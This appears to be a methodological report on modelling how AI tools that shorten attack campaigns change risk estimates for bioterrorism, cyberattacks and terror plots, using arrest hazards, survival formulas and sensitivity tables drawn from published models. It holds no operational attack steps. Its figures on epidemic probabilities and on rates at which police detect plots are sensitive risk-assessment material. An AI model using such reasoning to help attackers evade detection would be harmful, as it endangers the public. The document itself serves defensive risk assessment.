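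Analysts should do the calculation separately for each type of attacker, since a tool may help one type and not another. *Who Should We Fear More*, a model of biological risk, treats an attack as a chain of independent steps and assumes that powerful actors are rare and weak ones common. When the chain is long, the likeliest culprit is a powerful actor, but as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the likelier culprits. A tool that removes steps can therefore bring in new attackers, while a tool that only shortens steps mostly helps attackers who could already finish.

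Many published success rates come from records of real attempts, so they already reflect the attempts that police or security teams stopped. Such a rate is an estimate of q × S, and multiplying it by S would count detection twice. The assessor should instead multiply it by the ratio of S for the campaign being assessed to S for the recorded attempts.

### Where published models put time

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* contains nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing steps such as getting into a network and moving through it. None of these step probabilities depends on how long the step takes. Detection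 usually has no separate term, because getting caught counts as failing a step.

These models can still represent speed as a larger number of attempts, but that captures only part of its effect. An intruder who works twice as fast can make twice as many attempts, and each one is also more likely to succeed. With an hT of 1, the chance of success per attempt would rise by a factor of 1.65 and the number of successes by a factor of 3.3, while a model that changed only the number of attempts would show a factor of 2. The experts who estimated the effect of AI may have allowed for this when they raised the step probabilities, but nobody can separate out that adjustment afterwards.

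Time has a central place in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. If p(t) is the chance that an attacker who invests a time t succeeds, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to try, and a is the number of attempts a year, then

expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The assistant raises p(t) and safeguards lower it, but nothing ends an attempt except the attacker's own decision to stop. To include arrest, an assessor can weight each moment of possible success by the chance that the attacker is still free, which means replacing p(t) with

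∫₀ᵗ e^(−hu) p′(u) du

where p′(u) is the rate at which attackers succeed at time u.

The change matters most for patient attackers. Suppose every attacker is willing to work for a year. Without AI, if nobody were arrested, 5% would succeed after six months and another 5% after twelve. With AI, the same people would succeed after three and six months. The original formula gives 10% in both cases, so the tool appears to add no risk. With the hazard of arrest from Kaplan's plots, 0.09 a month, 4.6% succeed without the tool and 6.7% with it. If safeguards then delay every attacker by two months, the share who succeed with the tool falls to 5.6%. In the original formula, this delay would have no effect.

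The safeguards in the example also include reporting serious offenders to the authorities. The evaluators convert account bans into extra hours for the attacker, but a report that leads to an arrest ends the campaign, so it belongs in h.

The length of a campaign also determines how long a developer has to react. The hypothetical developer in the safety case allows itself a month to respond when someone finds a general way around the safeguards. In a simulation with example values, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level. A tool that sped up the attackers' work would shorten those three months, and a one-month response might then be too slow.

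| Model | Where time enters | Where detection enters |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | How long people persist, which affects laboratory success | A fixed operational success rate |
| *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | Attempts per attacker per year | Fixed probabilities for the steps of an attack |
| *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* | Time invested, which determines success | Only as time lost to account bans |

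### Whether Righetti's figures mean success or failure

Righetti multiplies six factors: the number of people with a given education and enough money, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the operational success rate, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. The operational success rate accounts for the risk of arrest and other practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials.

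Righetti's summary table gives operational figures of about 67% for biologists with laboratory doctorates and 33% for everyone else, and labels them as the shares who "would still be caught or stopped". In the body of the report, however, he defines the factor as a success rate and gives the biologists the higher figure because their activities look more legitimate. He also applies a rate of 65% to 33,000 capable biologists to get about 22,000 who could also overcome the practical obstacles.

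Righetti's final results agree with the body of his text. For his scenario with advanced AI, he reports a 1.05% annual probability of an epidemic. The rates in the body's detailed table, 65% for biologists and 26% for everyone else, give 1.1%. The inputs in the summary table give 1.4% if the figures are success rates and 2.4% if they are failure rates.

The figures are therefore success rates. The earlier statement that 67% of biologists and 33% of everyone else are stopped in his model followed the summary table. It should be about 35% of biologists and 74% of everyone else, so halving the duration improves the odds of the non-specialists more than those of the biologists.

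The figure for non-specialists remains uncertain because it is 26% in the detailed table, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. Righetti reaches 50% by raising an estimate of about 20% for novices in general, since anyone who has already managed the laboratory work is probably more capable or more determined than the average novice. The same adjustment applies to S, which should describe only the attackers who could succeed technically.

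### How much halving the duration could add

An upper bound comes from assuming that every operational failure results from a hazard that is constant over time. Halving the duration then replaces each operational success rate with its square root.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational success now | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| With half the duration | 81% | 51% | 51% |
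| Ratio | 1.24 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Laboratory success in Righetti's AI scenario | 20% to 40% | 1% to 11% | 0.1% to 1% |

Even at this bound, science graduates gain less than a factor of two, compared with the elevenfold rise in laboratory success that Righetti considers. Halving the length of everyone's campaign would raise the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.23%. In his AI scenario, it rises to about 1.1%, partly because he also assumes twice as many novices would try.

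Because the factors multiply, an assessor can use logarithms to divide a combined rise among them, a method also used with the cyber models. If science graduates became eleven times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, twice as likely to try and twice as fast, their successful attacks would rise 43-fold. The shorter duration would account for 18% of that rise on a logarithmic scale.

Duration matters more once novices are capable. In the AI scenario, halving the campaign's duration raises the annual probability from 1.1% to 2.0%, an increase of 0.9 percentage points instead of 0.07. Righetti's scenario includes AI help with both operational planning and laboratory work, but he leaves the operational success rates unchanged, so his estimate doesn't include this increase.

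The real gain is probably well below the bound. In one of his checks on the operational rate, Righetti assumes four obstacles: obtaining DNA, equipping a laboratory, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. Each has a 30% chance of stopping the attacker, so 24% of attackers get past all four. Only the risk from the police clearly grows with time. Halving the duration raises the chance of avoiding the police from 70% to 84%, and the overall rate from 24% to 29%, a ratio of 1.2.

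The bound can fail if the hazard rises over time. With a Weibull shape of 2, halving the duration would raise the science graduates' rate from 26% to 71%, a factor of 2.7. A shorter task would also let more people persist to the end, which could double the number who succeed in the laboratory. Multiplying this doubling by the constant-hazard bound gives a factor of about four, well below eleven.

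The elevenfold rise depends partly on speed. Righetti defines it by a trial in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete the laboratory work within three months. A tool could pass that test by making people faster or more able.

A factor of 1.4 in the annual probability is small compared with Righetti's uncertainty about the present risk, which has a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. But much of that uncertainty concerns inputs that a shorter campaign wouldn't change, such as how many people would try, so it largely cancels out when an assessor compares the risk with and without the tool.

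### How defenders respond to faster plots

The models so far assume that the hazard stays the same when attackers speed up. In Kaplan's (2010) *Terror Queues*, it depends on how many undercover agents are free to look for plots. An agent who discovers a plot can't look for others until the arrests are made.

In his main example, 100 plots begin each year and take a year on average if nobody stops them. There are 30 agents, each free agent finds any given plot at a rate of 0.1 a year, and a discovered plot occupies an agent for three months. If x is the number of undetected plots, y the number of busy agents and m the rate at which plots reach completion, a steady state requires

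100 = mx + 4y

0.1x(30 − y) = 4y

The first equation balances the plots that begin against those that end, and the second balances agents becoming busy against agents becoming free. With m = 1, there are 40 undetected plots and 15 busy agents. The 15 free agents give each plot a hazard of 1.5 a year, so 40% of plots succeed and the agents stop the other 60%.

Kaplan did not work out the effect of faster plots, but his equations give it.

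| Speed of plots | Success if the hazard stays at 1.5 | Success in Kaplan's model |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| Original | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Double | 57.1% | 52.5% |
| Four times | 72.7% | 65.2% |

When plots move twice as fast, agents discover fewer of them before completion, so fewer agents are busy. About 18 are free instead of 15, which raises the hazard to 1.8 a year and cancels roughly a quarter of the attackers' gain. To bring success back down to 40%, the authorities would need 45 agents, only 50% more, because the number of free agents has to double from 15 to 30 but the number of busy ones stays at the original 15.

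The same effect makes slowing attackers down less useful than a fixed hazard would suggest. Kaplan proposes lengthening plots as a policy and cites Israel's checkpoints in the West Bank. In his example, doubling the length of plots would cut the chance of success to 29%, rather than the 25% implied by a fixed hazard, because more agents would be tied up.

This correction is large only when real plots occupy a large share of the agents. Kaplan also applies the model to suicide bombings in Israel from 2000 to 2007, when an average of 19 attacks a year succeeded and the authorities stopped 66. For illustration, he assumes 50 teams, plots that take three months, and nine false leads for every real plot the teams break up. About 37 teams are following false leads and only four real plots. If plots moved twice as fast, the share that succeed would rise from 22% to 36%, which is within half a percentage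 point of the result with a fixed hazard.

Both examples assume that the authorities stop every plot they discover. That assumption is less likely to hold for faster plots, because an attack may take place while agents are still gathering evidence. The true success rate at double speed could therefore be higher than 52.5%.

### How attackers may use the time they save

An attacker with a faster tool doesn't have to attack sooner. The University of Maryland dissertation *On Terrorist Attacks and Estimation Methods* describes a "sequence hazard model", in which a terrorist group repeatedly decides whether to attack now or keep planning. Waiting improves the attack but increases the risk that someone disrupts the plan first.

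A simple case shows how this choice can affect a risk estimate. Suppose that the harm from an attack is proportional to the work put into it, and that the hazard, h, is 0.105 a month. The expected harm from an attack planned for month T is proportional to T × e^(−hT). This is greatest when T = 1/h, or 9.5 months, and the campaign has a 37% chance of surviving that long. If a tool doubles the pace of work, expected harm doubles at every T, so it is still greatest at 9.5 months. The tool doubles the harm from each successful attack without making successful attacks more frequent.

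If the group had repeated its original attack in half the time, its chance of survival would have risen to 61% and its expected harm would have been 1.65 times as high. An assessor who assumed this would underestimate the total gain and expect more attacks instead of larger ones. In practice, harm probably levels off as planning continues, in which case the group would use some of the saved time to attack earlier.

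*Analysis of a Strategic Terror Organization* models a similar choice between attacks that take one period to plan and larger ones that take two. If a campaign has a 60% chance of surviving each period, it has a 36% chance of surviving long enough to carry out the larger attack. Ignoring costs, the larger attack is worth the extra risk only if it would do at least 1.67 times the damage of the smaller one. If a tool halves both planning times, the chances rise to 77% for the smaller attack and 60% for the larger, which then needs to do only 1.29 times the damage. Faster planning can therefore shift the choice towards larger attacks.

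Past data may not reveal such a shift. The standard method for judging counterterrorism policies assumes that a policy multiplies the hazard of an attack by the same factor at all times. The dissertation tested that method on simulated data from a group that trades planning time against risk. The method failed to recover the policy's true effect, and the usual checks did not reveal the problem. The method also ignores the size of attacks, although a policy could make them rarer but worse. An assessor can allow for the attacker's choice by running the estimate twice, once for the same attack carried out sooner and once for a larger attack that takes as long as before.

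### Varying the inputs

Few of the inputs come from good data, so an assessor should find out how much each one matters. Five of them determine the gain in survival: h, T, k, the share w of the cumulative hazard that builds up with time, and the dispersion d of the durations. When every input can vary, the formula is

S = e^(−(1−w)hT) × (1 + whTd/k)^(−1/d)

At a d of zero, the second factor becomes e^(−whT/k). The original survival probability comes from setting k to 1.

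The table starts from a middle case in which survival rises from 35.1% to 40.3%, a ratio of 1.15 and a gain of 5.2 percentage points. Each row sets one input to its low value and then its high value, holding the others fixed.

| Input | Low, middle, high | Ratio at low and high | Gain in points at low and high |
|---|---|---|---|
| h, per month | 0.054, 0.09, 0.15 | 1.09, 1.24 | 4.8, 4.3 |
| T, in months | 3.6, 12, 25 | 1.05, 1.30 | 3.3, 3.6 |
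| k | 1.05, 1.4, 2 | 1.02, 1.28 | 0.8, 9.8 |
| w | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1.08, 1.28 | 2.6, 11.0 |
| d | 0, 0.25, 1 | 1.17, 1.11 | 5.7, 4.2 |

The range for h covers the earlier corrections for plots missing from the records. The low T is 108 days, the median planning time in the American Terrorism Study. The high T is 750 days, the top of Kaplan's 95% range for the time to an arrest or attack, so it is only a rough guide. The values of k run from saving about half a month in a year to halving the duration. The ranges for w and d are wide because there is little evidence for either.

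In this example, h and T change the ratio but hardly affect the gain in points, because a more dangerous campaign starts from a lower chance of survival. The gain in points depends mostly on k and w. Better measurements of how much time a tool saves, and of how much risk comes from time rather than from single acts, would therefore improve the estimate more than better arrest statistics would.

The next step is to vary the inputs together. Five inputs, each with a low and a high value, give 32 combinations. The ratio is below 1.2 in 24 of them and below 2 in 31, but it is 6.5 in the last one. That combination pairs the highest hazard with the longest campaign, so only 2.4% of attackers would have survived without the tool. The largest gain in percentage points, 25, comes from a different combination, where the ratio is 1.96.

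If the estimate concerns plots like Kaplan's, the assessor can discard every combination of inputs whose original survival probability lies outside 10% to 36%, the confidence interval for the share of plots that reached an attempt. Eight of the 32 combinations remain, with ratios from 1.01 to 1.96. The combination that gave a ratio of 6.5 is excluded, although each of its inputs was plausible alone.

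The eight combinations add between 0.3 and 25 percentage points to survival. With 20 campaigns a year and a q of 10%, that means between 0.01 and 0.5 extra successful attacks a year. An assessor should report this range with the ratios, and say whether the range allows for the responses of defenders and attackers.

A computer can give a finer picture by drawing thousands of random combinations of estimates. The cyber modellers do this, and they take all the estimates in each draw from the same expert. An expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others, and mixing experts would hide that connection. They also fixed one factor at a time, measured how much the spread of total risk changed, and found that no single factor explained most of the spread.

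The record may also lag behind events. In a simulation for *Terror Queues*, Kaplan suddenly raised the number of new plots from 100 to 150 a year. An agency that counted attacks and detections over the following year would have estimated 125 new plots a year and 56 undetected plots, when the true figures were 150 and about 65.

### Common errors and how to spot them

Testing a few extreme inputs reveals many mistakes. If k is 1 or h is zero, there should be no gain in survival. If k is very large, survival should approach e^(−(1−w)hT), the chance of surviving only the risky events.

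| Error | Sign in the output |
|---|---|
| Combining a yearly hazard with a duration in months | Survival is almost zero: 1.08 × 12 gives 0.0002% |
| Multiplying a recorded success rate by S | The estimate implies fewer past successes than the record contains |
| Reading a success rate as a failure rate | Attackers with better skills or cover do worse than novices |
| Treating the risk from single events as time-based | Survival approaches 100% as k grows, however many purchases the attack needs |
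| Using one speed-up factor for the whole campaign | The gain is the same whether the saved month was safe or dangerous |
| Taking T only from successful attacks | The estimate implies more past successes than the record contains |
| Including abandonment in both h and the persistence curve | More people give up in the model than in the data behind the curve |
| Keeping the hazard fixed when defenders are overstretched | Fewer plots occupy agents, but no more agents are free |

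Mistakes in the width of a range are harder to see. In two of the nine models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, those for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage fell when attackers gained access to the AI of late 2025. Language models had replaced the experts in these two cases. The damage fell partly because the language models predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. If damage is equally likely to be 5, 10 or 60 million dollars, the average is 25 million. If the range for attacks with AI is 8, 10 or 12 million, the average falls to 10 million, although the median is the same. Comparing medians as well as averages would expose the problem.
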